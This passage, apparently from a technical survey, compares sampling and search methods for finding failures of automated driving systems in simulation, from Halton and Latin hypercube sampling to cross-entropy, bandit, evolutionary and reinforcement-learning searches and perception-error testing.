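| 6 | 3/8, 2/9, 6/25 | 10 s | 4.67 m | 1.48 s |

If there is time for more runs, the tester continues the list. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reports that the bases of a Halton sequence must have no common factors, and that researchers have also used these sequences to generate tests for ordinary software. Sobol sequences, which use base 2 for every parameter, serve the same purpose.

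VerifAI includes a Halton sampler. *Paracosm* compared Halton sampling with random sampling in a scenario where a pedestrian crossed the road in front of a car driven by a neural network. The parameters were the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance when the pedestrian set off. With 100 tests each, the Halton points had a dispersion of 0.041 and the random points 0.092. By the slab argument, a 10 by 10 grid would have had 0.1. Ten of the Halton tests and seven of the random tests ended in a collision, a difference that could easily be chance.

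### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling spreads out the values of each parameter separately. For $N$ tests, the tester cuts every parameter's range into $N$ equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different parameters at random, using each value once. With four tests of the right turn, one delay comes from each of the intervals 7–9, 9–11, 11–13 and 13–15 seconds, and the distances and pauses are spread in the same way.

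Sorokin and colleagues use this method to choose the first scenarios of their search. Every parameter takes as many values as there are tests, so values don't repeat as they do in a grid. However, the method guarantees nothing about pairs of parameters, and an unlucky shuffle can pair all the long delays with the long distances. The slices also depend on $N$, so a tester who is later able to run more tests may have to draw the whole set again, as with a grid.

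### Why even spacing stops helping

With ten parameters, cutting each range in half divides the parameter space into 1,024 blocks. Seventy tests can reach at most 70 of them, so at least 93% of the blocks stay empty however the tester spaces the points.

Spacing points evenly also has a limited effect on the chance of a hit. In Latin hypercube sampling, each point taken alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the space, so $N$ points land in the failure region $Np$ times on average, the same as independent random points. Spacing can raise the chance of at least one hit only by making the hits less clumped, and that chance can't exceed $Np$.

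| Share of space that fails | Tests | Chance of a hit with random points | Most that even spacing could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 76% | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.032% | 70 | 2.22% | 2.24% |

Even spacing can therefore help noticeably only if the number of tests is comparable to $1/p$ or larger. When many parameters have to take particular values at once, $p$ is tiny and almost no practical search can run that many tests.

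A simulation by Bergstra and Bengio fits this. They hid boxes that filled 1% of a three- or five-dimensional space and counted how often each method found them. Sobol sequences succeeded more often than random sampling, by a few percentage points, and the advantage was clearest between 100 and 300 trials, where $Np$ is between 1 and 3. Latin hypercube sampling did no better than random sampling.

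Halton sequences have another problem when there are many parameters. The ninth and tenth parameters use bases 23 and 29. Over the first 22 points, one takes the values 1/23, 2/23, 3/23 and so on while the other takes 1/29, 2/29, 3/29 and so on, so the points lie on a straight line. Of 70 tests, almost a third would be on that line, and none of those would combine a low value of one parameter with a high value of the other. Shuffling the digits breaks up the pattern. *A randomized Halton algorithm in R* (2017) reports that several fixed ways of shuffling still left conspicuous patterns, and that random shuffles appeared to avoid serious ones.

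The theoretical guarantees weaken too. *Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation* (2019) gives the growth rate of star discrepancy as $(\ln N)^d/N$ for Halton sequences and $1/\sqrt N$ for random points. With ten parameters, and ignoring the omitted constants, the Halton rate is better only beyond about $10^{39}$ points. Halton points may be much more even in practice than this rate implies, but the rate provides no assurance for a tester with 70 runs. If the number of parameters is fixed, the largest empty box, which measures dispersion, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ in the best point sets. However, one known bound has a constant that grows faster than exponentially with the number of parameters, according to *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* (2015).

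Independent random points are also hard to improve on in theory. Arman and Litvak (2024), in *Minimal dispersion on the cube and the torus*, found smaller point sets with the same dispersion by drawing random points and then adding one to each box that was still empty. The reduction in points is modest for a wide range of box sizes.

All of these methods are passive. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) found that an active sampler could detect critical scenarios faster, but Halton sampling was better for revealing patterns across the whole space.

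### Where a grid is still reasonable

A grid is often practical with two or three parameters. The emergency-braking test by Sorokin and colleagues had three parameters and each run took about 30 seconds, so three hours allowed 360 runs, enough for a grid with seven values per parameter (343 runs). Their cut-in scenario had four parameters and a limit of about 320 runs, which is enough for four values each (256 runs) but not five (625).

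Fast runs have the same effect. If the driving system is a formula and each run takes a hundredth of a second, the ten-parameter grid takes 27 hours, compared with 99 years at 320 seconds per run.

A grid is also useful for mapping the whole failure boundary. In the example of the car braking for a pedestrian, a tester can go along a row of the grid and find the two neighboring speeds between which the result changes from a stop to a crash. If the result changes only once in that row, the boundary lies between those two speeds, so the error in locating it is at most the grid spacing. Random points give no such fixed limit. But if a grid has three parameters with seven values each, halving the spacing raises the number of values per parameter to 13 and the number of runs from 343 to 2,197.

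How well a grid works also depends on the shape of the failure region. In Bergstra and Bengio's simulation, some grids were the best method for finding cubes, though most were the worst. No grid was competitive for elongated boxes, where some parameters hardly mattered. These boxes were parallel to the grid's axes, and Bergstra and Bengio point out that a grid could do about as well as random sampling if the boxes were tilted. Many failure regions in driving may be tilted, like the braking car's, which has a sloping edge.

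The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters only for full grids. *On the Dispersion of Sparse Grids* (2017) describes grids that combine fine steps in a few parameters with coarse steps in the rest. According to a bound that Hinrichs and colleagues list, a sparse grid over ten parameters needs at most 400 points to guarantee a dispersion of 0.2 or less, while a full grid needs 9,765,625.

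Whether random sampling has an advantage over a grid in high dimensions therefore depends on what the tester wants to cover. Suppose the tester wants to be certain of hitting every cube-shaped failure region that covers $1/n$ of each parameter's range. With $d$ parameters, the space divides into $n^d$ such cubes and each needs its own test, so no fixed set of tests can do this with fewer runs than the full grid. If the tester instead wants to leave no untested box, of any shape, larger than a share $\varepsilon$ of the space, a full grid needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ runs, while the number of random runs that achieves this on average grows only in proportion to $d$.

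## Search that learns from earlier simulations

Active samplers, unlike grids, random samples and Halton sequences, use the results of earlier runs to choose the next concrete scenario. For example, if the right turn with the hesitating pedestrian keeps failing at starting delays of 10 to 12 seconds, an active sampler tries more delays in that range.

The *Search Techniques* page of the VerifAI toolkit's documentation lists three active samplers: cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. A fourth, based on multi-armed bandits, followed in 2021. Other tools use evolutionary search, surrogate models or reinforcement learning. Some of these methods learn only from whether a run failed, while others also use the robustness value, so they can learn from near misses.

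### Cross-entropy

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method in the late 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events, and soon adapted it to optimisation. The method draws samples from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the samples with the best results, and repeats.

VerifAI's version divides the range of each scenario parameter into equal intervals called buckets and gives each bucket a probability. To choose a scenario, it picks one bucket for each parameter and then a value inside that bucket. An example configuration in ScenicRules' documentation uses five buckets, an alpha of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.

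With five buckets, each starts with a probability of 0.20. Suppose that alpha is the share of the old probabilities that the sampler keeps after a counterexample, and that the remaining 0.1 goes to the bucket where the counterexample was. That bucket's new probability is

$$0.9\times 0.20+0.1\times 1=0.28,$$

and each of the other four falls to 0.18. If the scenario has four parameters, the buckets divide the parameter space into $5^4=625$ cells. The chance of drawing the cell with the counterexample rises from $0.20^4$ to $0.28^4$, which makes it 3.8 times as likely as before. More counterexamples in the same cell soon have a much larger effect:

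| Counterexamples in one cell | Probability of its bucket, for each parameter | Probability of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.61% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 27% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 66% |

The documentation gives a value for alpha but no formula, and the convention varies. ESIEE's *Stochastic optimization* defines alpha as the weight of the new samples. Under that convention, a setting of 0.9 would raise the bucket from 0.20 to 0.92 at once, and 72% of later draws would land in the cell of a single counterexample. That would be a strange way to search, so the first reading is more likely, but a tester should check the code before changing the setting.

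The threshold matters even more. If the probabilities change only after runs with a robustness value below the threshold, a threshold of 0 means that the sampler learns nothing before the first counterexample. Until then, it draws evenly from the whole space and takes as long as random sampling to find a failure, which is 50 runs on average for a failure region of 2% and 3,125 for one of 0.032%. A tester can raise the threshold to 1 metre, say, so that the sampler also learns from near misses. The textbook method has no fixed threshold and learns from the best share of each batch, such as the best tenth.

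### Failures in opposite corners

The sampler has a separate set of probabilities for each parameter, so it can't represent combinations. Suppose there are two parameters, and the system fails only if both are in their lowest bucket or both are in their highest. After the sampler finds equal numbers of counterexamples of each kind, each parameter's lowest and highest buckets have probabilities close to one half. About a quarter of the runs then have both parameters low, and about a quarter have both high. The other half combine a low value with a high one, and none of those fail.

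A hit rate of one half is still far better than the 8% from random sampling. With ten parameters, however, the samples would be spread over 1,024 corners, only two of which contain failures. About one run in 512 would find a failure, even though each parameter value looks well chosen on its own.

The even split doesn't last, either. If chance raises the probability of the lowest bucket to 0.6 for both parameters and lowers that of the highest to 0.4, 36% of the runs land in one failing corner and 16% in the other. The first corner then supplies 69% of the new counterexamples, so later runs sample it even more often. Eventually nearly all the counterexamples come from that corner, and the tester has little reason to suspect that the other is just as dangerous. Storing a probability for every cell would avoid this, but with ten parameters there are far too many probabilities to estimate from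 a few hundred runs.

### Multi-armed bandits

A gambler with several slot machines has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and the machines that have hardly been tried. Viswanadha and colleagues treated the buckets as the machines. For each parameter, their sampler picks the bucket with the highest value of

$$Q_j=\hat\mu_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of runs in bucket $j$ that were counterexamples, $t$ is the number of runs so far and $T_j$ is the number of those runs in bucket $j$.

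Suppose that, of 100 runs so far, 40 used bucket A and found eight counterexamples, while ten used bucket B and found none. Bucket A scores $0.20+0.48=0.68$ and bucket B scores $0+0.96=0.96$, so the next run uses B. If runs with B continue to be safe, its score drops below A's after about ten more. Before the first counterexample, the first term is zero for every bucket, so the sampler always picks the least-used bucket and spreads the values of each parameter evenly, much as Latin hypercube sampling does.

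This sampler can't permanently abandon a bucket, but it still chooses each parameter separately, so it also has trouble when counterexamples lie in opposite corners of the search space. The paper's text defines $\hat\mu_j$ as a proportion, but its step-by-step listing uses a count of counterexamples. With counts, bucket A would score 8.48 against 0.96, and the sampler would hardly explore.

Viswanadha and colleagues compared samplers on seven traffic situations from an American list of events that lead to crashes, such as an oncoming car turning left across the ego vehicle's path. Each search ran in CARLA for 30 minutes, and a run counted as a failure, or counterexample, if the ego vehicle's centre came within 5 metres of another vehicle's. Cross-entropy sampling found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer and Halton sampling the fewest. From plots of the sampled points,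 the researchers concluded that the bandit sampler best balanced the number of counterexamples with their variety. They did not include uniform random sampling in the comparison.

They also ran five simulations at a time, which allowed 2.73 to 5.04 times as many runs in half an hour, depending on the situation. The gain varied partly because some scenario programs end a run early, which leaves time for more runs. An active sampler doesn't learn proportionally more from the extra runs, though, because it has to choose some scenarios before it has the results of others.

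The bandit can also handle several requirements ranked by priority. It keeps a list of the worst sets of violations so far. When a run produces a worse set, the sets it outranks are removed, and only those still on the list count towards the buckets' scores. The search can therefore build up from runs that break one requirement to runs that break several. In the test with five other vehicles at an intersection, the search with a priority order broke four of the five distance requirements at once with one simulator and all five with parallel simulators. Without a priority order, it broke three with one simulator and four with parallel simulators.

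### Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation

Simulated annealing repeatedly runs a simulation at a point close to the current one in the parameter space and moves there if the robustness value is lower. If the value is higher by an amount $\Delta$, it still moves there with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$, the temperature, falls as the search goes on. A step that raises the robustness value by 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance when $T$ is 1 and a 0.7% chance when $T$ is 0.1. Accepting such steps early on lets the search leave a local minimum that contains no failure.

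The method assumes that neighbouring scenarios have similar robustness values. If the temperature falls too fast, the search can get stuck in the first local minimum it finds, and if it falls too slowly, the search is little better than a random walk. A tester who switches from metres to centimetres also has to adjust $T$, because $\Delta$ becomes 100 times larger. Each step depends on the result of the last one, so a tester who wants to use five simulators at once has to run five separate searches.

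Bayesian optimisation chooses each new point by fitting a model to all the earlier results. The model is usually a Gaussian process, like the one in GUARD, which gives a predicted robustness value $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for each untested point $x$. A common rule is to simulate the point where $\mu(x)-2\sigma(x)$ is lowest. If the model predicts 0.5 metres with an uncertainty of 0.1 at one point and 1.5 metres with an uncertainty of 1 at another, the scores are 0.3 and −0.5. The search simulates the second point, which has a safer predicted value but is uncertain enough that it could be a failure.

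This suits simulations that take minutes each, since calculating the next point takes little time by comparison. However, the time needed to fit a Gaussian process with the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about 1,000 times as long. A Gaussian process also usually assumes that the results change smoothly. If perception software loses a pedestrian only in a narrow range of angles, the robustness value can drop suddenly there, and a smooth model may still predict a comfortable margin throughout that range. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* that adaptive searches of this kind are largely restricted to simple scenarios and struggle with many parameters.

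### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search simulates a group of scenarios, called a population, and keeps the most dangerous ones. It makes new scenarios from those by changing some values at random (mutation) or by combining the values of two scenarios (crossover), then simulates the new generation and repeats. Seventy runs allow only seven generations of ten scenarios, so the method usually needs fast simulations or a lot of time.

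Crossover helps if parts of a dangerous scenario stay dangerous in a new combination. In a scenario with a cyclist on the left and a braking car ahead, they might stay dangerous if each makes the situation harder on its own, but this is less likely if the danger depends on the exact timing between them.

NSGA-II is a widely used evolutionary algorithm that optimises for several goals at once. Suppose the goals are to bring the ego vehicle close to a pedestrian and close to an oncoming car. Scenario A comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian and 6 metres of the car, B within 5 and 2 metres, and C within 4 and 7 metres. A comes closer than C to both the pedestrian and the car, so the algorithm ranks A above C. Neither A nor B comes closer to both, so they rank equally. When there are too many scenarios of equal rank to keep, NSGA-II keeps those whose results differ most from the rest. This encourages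 variety in the results, but the parameter values behind them may still be very similar.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues added decision trees to NSGA-II. After some generations, a decision tree uses rules such as "pedestrian speed above 1.5 m/s" to divide the parameter space into regions with many dangerous scenarios and regions with few. The evolutionary search then continues inside the dangerous regions, and the method refits the tree as results come in. Engineers can also read the rules to see where failures occur. But each rule tests only one parameter, so a tree needs many rules to approximate a sloping boundary like the braking car's. The search may also abandon a region if its few early runs produced no failures.

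Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, used a simpler evolutionary search to test the planning software of Apollo 7.0. They first analysed the code and found 80 possible transitions between situations such as lane following and an unprotected right turn. For each starting scenario, the search mutated the behaviour of the other vehicles and kept the variants with the highest danger scores. Of 20,635 runs, 520 (2.5%) were hazardous. The code analysis helped them choose starting scenarios, which a purely black-box search would have had to find by luck.

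### Surrogate models

A surrogate model predicts the result of a simulation without running it. The tester trains the model on earlier results and uses it to rate thousands of untested scenarios in seconds. The tester then simulates the scenarios rated most dangerous and retrains the model on the new results. The predictions save time only if they are right often enough. Early in a search, there may be no failures for the model to learn from.

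One solution is to train the surrogate in advance on a different system. Yang and colleagues tested this on two games and a simulated two-legged walker instead of cars. They measured how well the surrogate ranked failures above safe runs using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. In one game, three agents had to reach landmarks without bumping into each other. A surrogate trained on another version of the agents scored 0.119. Regular retraining over 150,000 tests of the actual agents raised the score to 0.592. In the other game, the score rose only from 0.081 to 0.156, and many of the predictions were still poor.

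The search drew 20% of its tests from the ordinary distribution of situations, whatever the surrogate predicted. In the second game, leaving out this random share gave a lower average precision (0.127), because the search kept returning to failures that were easy to predict. The random share also helps when the surrogate wrongly predicts that an entire failure region is safe. The search still hits that region at one fifth of the rate of pure random sampling, so finding it should take at most about five times as many tests.

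A second version of the method, meant for small test budgets, blends three surrogates and learns only how much weight to give each. This raised the score in the landmark game from 0.213 to 0.541 after 10,000 tests. However, one of the surrogates had been trained on the agents under test, and a tester of a new system would not normally have such a surrogate. At 320 seconds per run, 10,000 tests would take 37 days.

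### Reinforcement learning

The samplers described so far choose their values before a run begins. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent controls another road user and chooses an action at every time step. It receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. An agent that sets both throttle and steering at each of 300 steps makes 600 choices per run, far too many for a grid or a set of buckets to cover. The agent can find manoeuvres that nobody wrote into the scenario program, but this may take thousands of runs, and what it learns applies to the version of the driving system it trained against.

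Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures rather than any failure. At each step the agent adds a disturbance, for example to a pedestrian's movement or a sensor reading. The reward goes down as disturbances become less probable, and there is a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. If disturbances are normally distributed, one of $x$ standard deviations reduces the reward by $x^2/2$. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation reduce it by 5 in total, while a single one of four standard deviations reduces it by 8, so training favours a crash caused by the ten small disturbances over one caused by the single large one. Whether that crash is more likely in practice depends on how well the assumed probabilities match traffic.

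In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with the cross-entropy method. An adversarial car drove in front of several vehicles with adaptive cruise control and tried to make them crash into each other without crashing itself. The vehicles were all in one lane in the platoon test and could change between several lanes in the other test. The reinforcement learning agent received 346 numbers with data from several lidar scanners, chose continuous steering and acceleration commands, and learned with the soft actor-critic method. The results are averages of four repetitions.

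| Test | Method | Counterexamples per 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Counterexamples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 527.75 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Platoon | Reinforcement learning | 103.75 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 117.75 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 154.75 | 7.2 | 77 |

Reinforcement learning found more counterexamples per run on the multi-lane road, but its runs took more than three times as long. Cross-entropy found about ten times as many counterexamples per hour as reinforcement learning in the platoon and 2.5 times as many on the multi-lane road. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures include training time. If they don't, the hourly gap is even wider for a tester who has to train an agent first.

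The two methods searched different spaces. Cross-entropy chose values for a human-written manoeuvre template, while the agent had to learn how to drive. The researchers suggest that the template explains part of the large gap between the methods in the platoon case. It may be fairer to conclude that a good template helps a lot when somebody already knows which manoeuvre is dangerous.

The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning found more realistic counterexamples, because its adversarial cars behaved more like ordinary ones. On the multi-lane road, the difference from ordinary driving was 0.009 for reinforcement learning and 0.087 for cross-entropy. But the standard deviations were 0.171 and 0.150, so four repetitions are too few to support that conclusion. The reward may also have limited the agent's performance. The agent earned points for forward movement and speed during a run,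 but the robustness value affected the reward only at the end, as a success or a failure.

### Comparisons with random sampling

Neither this study nor the 2021 VerifAI comparison included uniform random sampling, so they can't show how much the learning contributed. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *From Particles to Perils*. They ran Apollo 8.0 in CARLA with 20 other road users, who adjusted their movements during each run to provoke a violation. They compared several methods of choosing the starting positions, giving each method 400 runs, repeated four times.

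One method uses random positions, and another uses NSGA-II with violations and variety as its two goals. The researchers' method, PToP, first generates random candidates and picks the one farthest from all earlier tests. A surrogate model then predicts how dangerous each road user's position is, and PToP moves at most five road users towards more dangerous positions while pushing them apart. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, which could be a collision with another vehicle, crossing a solid lane line, running a red light or standing still unnecessarily for more than 15 seconds.

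| Starting positions | Town 1 (urban) | Town 4 (motorway) | Town 7 (rural) | Town 10 (large city) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.0% | 15.2% | 26.1% | 17.1% |
| NSGA-II | 20.7% | 14.4% | 27.3% | 18.5% |
| PToP | 23.1% | 18.3% | 30.1% | 19.8% |
| PToP without the distance step | 20.2% | 15.1% | 27.2% | 16.3% |

Random positions beat the evolutionary search in two towns and lost in two, and the difference was never more than 1.4 percentage points. PToP beat both in every town. But its reported improvement of up to 27.68% is a relative gain over a different method, and its lead over random positions was between 2 and 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that lead excludes zero only in Town 4. In Town 1 the midpoint of the interval is negative although the averages show a gain, so the published figures aren't quite consistent.

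The last row is the most surprising. When PToP used its surrogate model without the step that keeps tests far apart, it did worse than random positions in three of the four towns, so learning where the danger lies was apparently not enough by itself.

This experiment can't show whether learning from earlier simulations beats random search when failures are rare. With a violation in 15% of runs, 19 random runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which leaves little room for improvement. The road users' movements also responded to danger in every version, so even in the random search only their starting positions were random.

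### When the results can guide a search

A search can need far fewer runs than random sampling when failures are rare and the robustness value falls as the search gets closer to one. In the earlier example, a system fails only if each of five parameters is in a particular fifth of its range, and random sampling needs about 9,360 runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. If the robustness value falls whenever one more parameter enters its critical fifth, whatever the other values are, the search can work on one parameter at a time, trying all five parts of its range and keeping the one with the lowest robustness value. This takes at most 21 runs, one to start and four alternatives for each parameter.

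If the robustness value stays the same until all five parameters are right, those 21 runs don't show which values are right. The five parameters divide the space into 3,125 cells, only one of which contains the failure, and each safe run rules out only the cell it tested. Any search that never repeats a cell takes 1,563 runs on average, whatever order it uses, while independent random draws take 3,125. A search can therefore improve on random draws only by avoiding repeats, which requires just a list of tested cells.

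A misleading robustness value is worse for a search than a flat one. Suppose the smallest distance to a pedestrian shrinks steadily as the starting delay approaches 8 seconds but never drops below 3 metres, a safe distance. All the failures occur in a narrow band around 13 seconds, and the distance is large on either side of it. A search that follows the robustness value will spend most of its runs near 8 seconds, and random sampling may well find the failures first. This could happen with a perception error, because the distance to a pedestrian doesn't indicate that the software is about to stop detecting them.

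A tester can check for these problems by first running a small random sample. If several runs fail, learning may not be worth the effort unless the tester wants many counterexamples. If none fail but the robustness values vary smoothly with the parameters, an active sampler can use those values to choose the next simulations. Keeping a share of random runs throughout, as Yang and colleagues do, protects against cases where the score steers the search away from failures.

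### Many copies of one failure

An active sampler that works well can produce hundreds of counterexamples that all expose the same fault. In the cross-entropy example, after 20 counterexamples in one cell, 66% of new runs land in that cell, and a new run is about 4,600 times less likely than at the start to land in a given cell that shares no buckets with it. Scoring samplers by the number of counterexamples rewards this, since the easiest way to find another failure is to change the last one slightly.

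Kim and colleagues grouped their 520 hazardous runs into 156 distinct cases using Apollo's internal messages and simulator data. They then manually traced these cases to 15 root causes, an average of about 35 runs per cause. When they patched four of the causes, the corresponding failures disappeared.

Some searches reward variety directly. NSGA-II can treat the average distance to the other scenarios as a second goal, but this didn't help much in experiments by Liang and colleagues. The violations found from its starting positions were no more varied than those found from random ones. In Town 1, the average distance between violating scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.300 for NSGA-II, 0.302 for random positions and 0.331 for PToP, which fell to 0.301 without its distance step. Evidently, comparing each candidate with all earlier tests makes scenarios differ from one another, but pushing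 road users apart within a scenario doesn't have that effect.

A search can also change direction when it stops making progress. In *Teach-to-Crash*, one language model writes scenarios in batches of ten, and a stronger model gives it new instructions when recent collision results stop improving. In CARLA, 90.8% of its scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for a genetic algorithm called PAFOT. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 compared with 136, but its results varied much more.

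*Teach-to-Crash* measures variety by comparing lists of each vehicle's position and speed at every step, with speeds rounded down to a multiple of 10 mph. The distance between two scenarios is the fraction of distinct entries that appear in only one list. With two vehicles and three steps, each list has six entries. If five match, there are seven distinct entries, two of which appear in only one list, so the distance is 2/7, or 0.29. Because of the rounding, changing a speed from 29 to 31 mph affects the distance, but the larger change from 32 to 38 mph does not.

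Such measures compare the scenarios, not the faults they expose. A varied set of counterexamples is more likely to expose several faults, but two very different traffic situations can still trigger the same mistake in the planner.

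## Finding failures of camera and lidar perception

A sampler may choose only three scenario parameters for each run, but the simulator uses them to compute camera images, and a single colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values. A neural network then has to find any pedestrians in the image. The parameters alone aren't enough to predict whether it will succeed, because moving one object can change outlines, shadows and background at once.

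### From a parked car to the brakes

In this example, the sampler moves a parked car half a metre, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the car. The steps below follow the design of Sim-ATAV, a testing framework that Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues presented in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*.

1. The simulator renders a new image, in which the parked car hides the pedestrian's legs.
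2. The detector, a neural network, draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. With the legs hidden, the pedestrian's box may be too small or missing.
3. The tracking software converts the size and position of the box into a location and follows it from image to image to predict where the pedestrian is going. If the box is too small, the pedestrian can seem farther away.
4. The controller brakes if it predicts that the pedestrian will be too close in front of the car. If the location is wrong, it may brake late.

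A robustness value based on distance reflects only the end of this chain, which is why it can drop without warning when detection fails.

A follow-up study, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), added lidar and radar. Its lidar software groups nearby points, so a pedestrian close to a parked car could end up in the car's group. The software then compares the size of each group with the usual sizes of cars and pedestrians. When the sensors disagree, the system takes the object's type from the camera and its position from the lidar or radar, so a wrong lidar position can override a correct one from the camera.

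### Compositional falsification

In their 2017 emergency-braking study, Dreossi and colleagues used two imaginary detectors, one always right and one always wrong, in a method called compositional falsification. Let $U$ be the set of driving situations described without images, such as all combinations of starting speed and distance.

1. With the always-right detector, find the set $U^+$ of situations in which the system meets the specification. Outside $U^+$, the system fails even with perfect detection.
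2. With the always-wrong detector, find the corresponding set $U^-$.
3. Take the situations in $U^+$ that are not in $U^-$. In this "region of uncertainty", detection decides the outcome.
4. Generate images that belong to the region, run only the real detector on them, and record its errors.
5. Simulate the whole system with those errors. Any run that violates the specification is a counterexample. If there are none, update the region and repeat from step 4.

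Steps 1 and 2 need no images and step 4 needs no driving, which makes the search much smaller.

The researchers tried this on a simulated car approaching a stationary one. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 miles per hour and the distance from 0 to 60 metres. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relied on a camera and an image classifier. The specification in this experiment was that the cars never collide.

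For step 4, the researchers generated images of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran 1,000 of these images through each of two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both now long out of date. AlexNet tended to recognise the car in either lane but miss it in the middle of the road. The table shows what happened when they put some of AlexNet's errors into the full simulation.

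| Starting speed | Distance of the missed car | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | safe |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | safe |

At 25 mph, missing the car at 40 metres led to a collision, but missing it at 45 metres did not. The researchers also reran two of the collisions with the car farther to one side, where AlexNet recognised it. The robustness values rose to 9.09 and 12.41, so the missed detections had caused those collisions.

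Inception-v3 missed a car 4.88 metres away, but this isolated error could not have mattered because the system used radar instead of the camera at that distance.

The method assumes that the worst case is a detector that is always wrong, which is reasonable if detecting an obstacle can only make the car brake sooner. But a planner could perform worse with a detector that sees a pedestrian intermittently than with one that never sees the pedestrian. If the system is safe with both imaginary detectors, step 3 leaves the situation out, and the search misses any failure that intermittent detection causes.

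In a second experiment, the researchers tested a small network that detected cows on the road and classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They directly varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, instead of using imaginary detectors as before. They found a cluster of images in which the network missed the cow. Most of the misclassified images they tried in simulation led to a collision, but they don't report how many they tried.

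### Sim-ATAV: covering arrays and simulated annealing

Tuncali and colleagues searched directly for failures of the whole driving system. Their ego vehicle drove down a one-way street between parked cars while a pedestrian walked out, crossed in front of it and turned back. Another car had stopped ahead at a pedestrian crossing. The system had only a camera and SqueezeDet, a small detector they had trained further on simulated images.

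The scenario had 16 parameters:

- the colours and models of five cars;
- the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers;
- whether there was fog;
- the starting positions of the ego vehicle and one other car, and the pedestrian's walking speed.

Five colours, five models and four values for each of the last three parameters give 31.25 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 runs included all 2,562 possible pairs of values. The search then took the runs closest to the boundary between collision and no collision, kept their colours, models and fog setting, and varied the positions and walking speed by simulated annealing.

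The researchers compared simulated annealing with two other strategies, in 20 trials of 200 runs each. One varied the positions and speed at random after the covering array, and the other chose everything at random. On average, simulated annealing came closest to the boundary and the fully random search was farthest from it.

This doesn't show that simulated annealing finds more failures. Collisions were easy to find in this scenario, so the researchers looked for narrow misses and very slow collisions instead. They also report the averages only in a chart.

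The 2019 follow-up did count collisions, in a similar scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian. Of 195 covering-array runs, 67 ended in a collision. Simulated annealing then started from seven runs that had passed and found five more collisions with a budget of 300 simulations. The covering array therefore found most of the collisions, before any search that used earlier results.

### When a detection error matters

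Two runs from the 2018 study show that a detection error alone is a poor predictor of a collision. In the first run, the detector repeatedly missed a white car ahead, but the ego vehicle steered around it. Simulated annealing then changed only the positions and the walking speed. In the second run, the detector missed the white car again, and the ego vehicle drove into the back of it.

The timing of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a car travels at 13 metres per second towards a pedestrian 35 metres away, and its camera takes ten images per second. The tracking software ignores an object until the detector has found it in three images in a row. The car then needs 18.6 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example. At constant speed it would take 27 images before reaching the pedestrian. Two detectors each find the pedestrian in 18 of them:

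| Detector | Images in which it misses the pedestrian | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| A | the first nine | Starts to react after the twelfth image and stops 2 metres short |
| B | every third one | Never reacts and hits the pedestrian at full speed |

On stored images, both detectors would score 67%. Detector B never misses the pedestrian for more than a tenth of a second at a time, but its brief errors together cause a collision.

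Perception software can also detect an object but get its location wrong. In one simulation from the follow-up, the software misjudged the position of an oncoming car, so the ego vehicle failed to predict that their paths would cross and braked too late to avoid a crash.

To separate such cases, the follow-up wrote specifications for perception as well as for collisions. One requires a sensor to find any visible object within a set time $t$:

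$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{visible and not detected} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,t]}(\text{detected or not visible})\big).$$

A run violates another specification if a collision occurs shortly after a period in which a sensor missed or misplaced a visible object. Of the 195 covering-array runs, 67 violated it, the same number that ended in a collision. Since every violation includes a collision, every collision apparently followed a perception error.

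This still doesn't prove that the errors caused the collisions. The ego vehicle started at up to 30 metres per second, and the researchers arranged for the pedestrian to be in front of it 1.4 seconds before a possible impact. At the top speed that leaves 42 metres, but the car in the earlier braking example would need about 85 metres to stop. Some of these collisions might therefore have happened even with perfect detection. Repeating them with an always-right detector, like the one Dreossi and colleagues used in their first step, would show which ones.

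### Testing and retraining a car detector with Scenic

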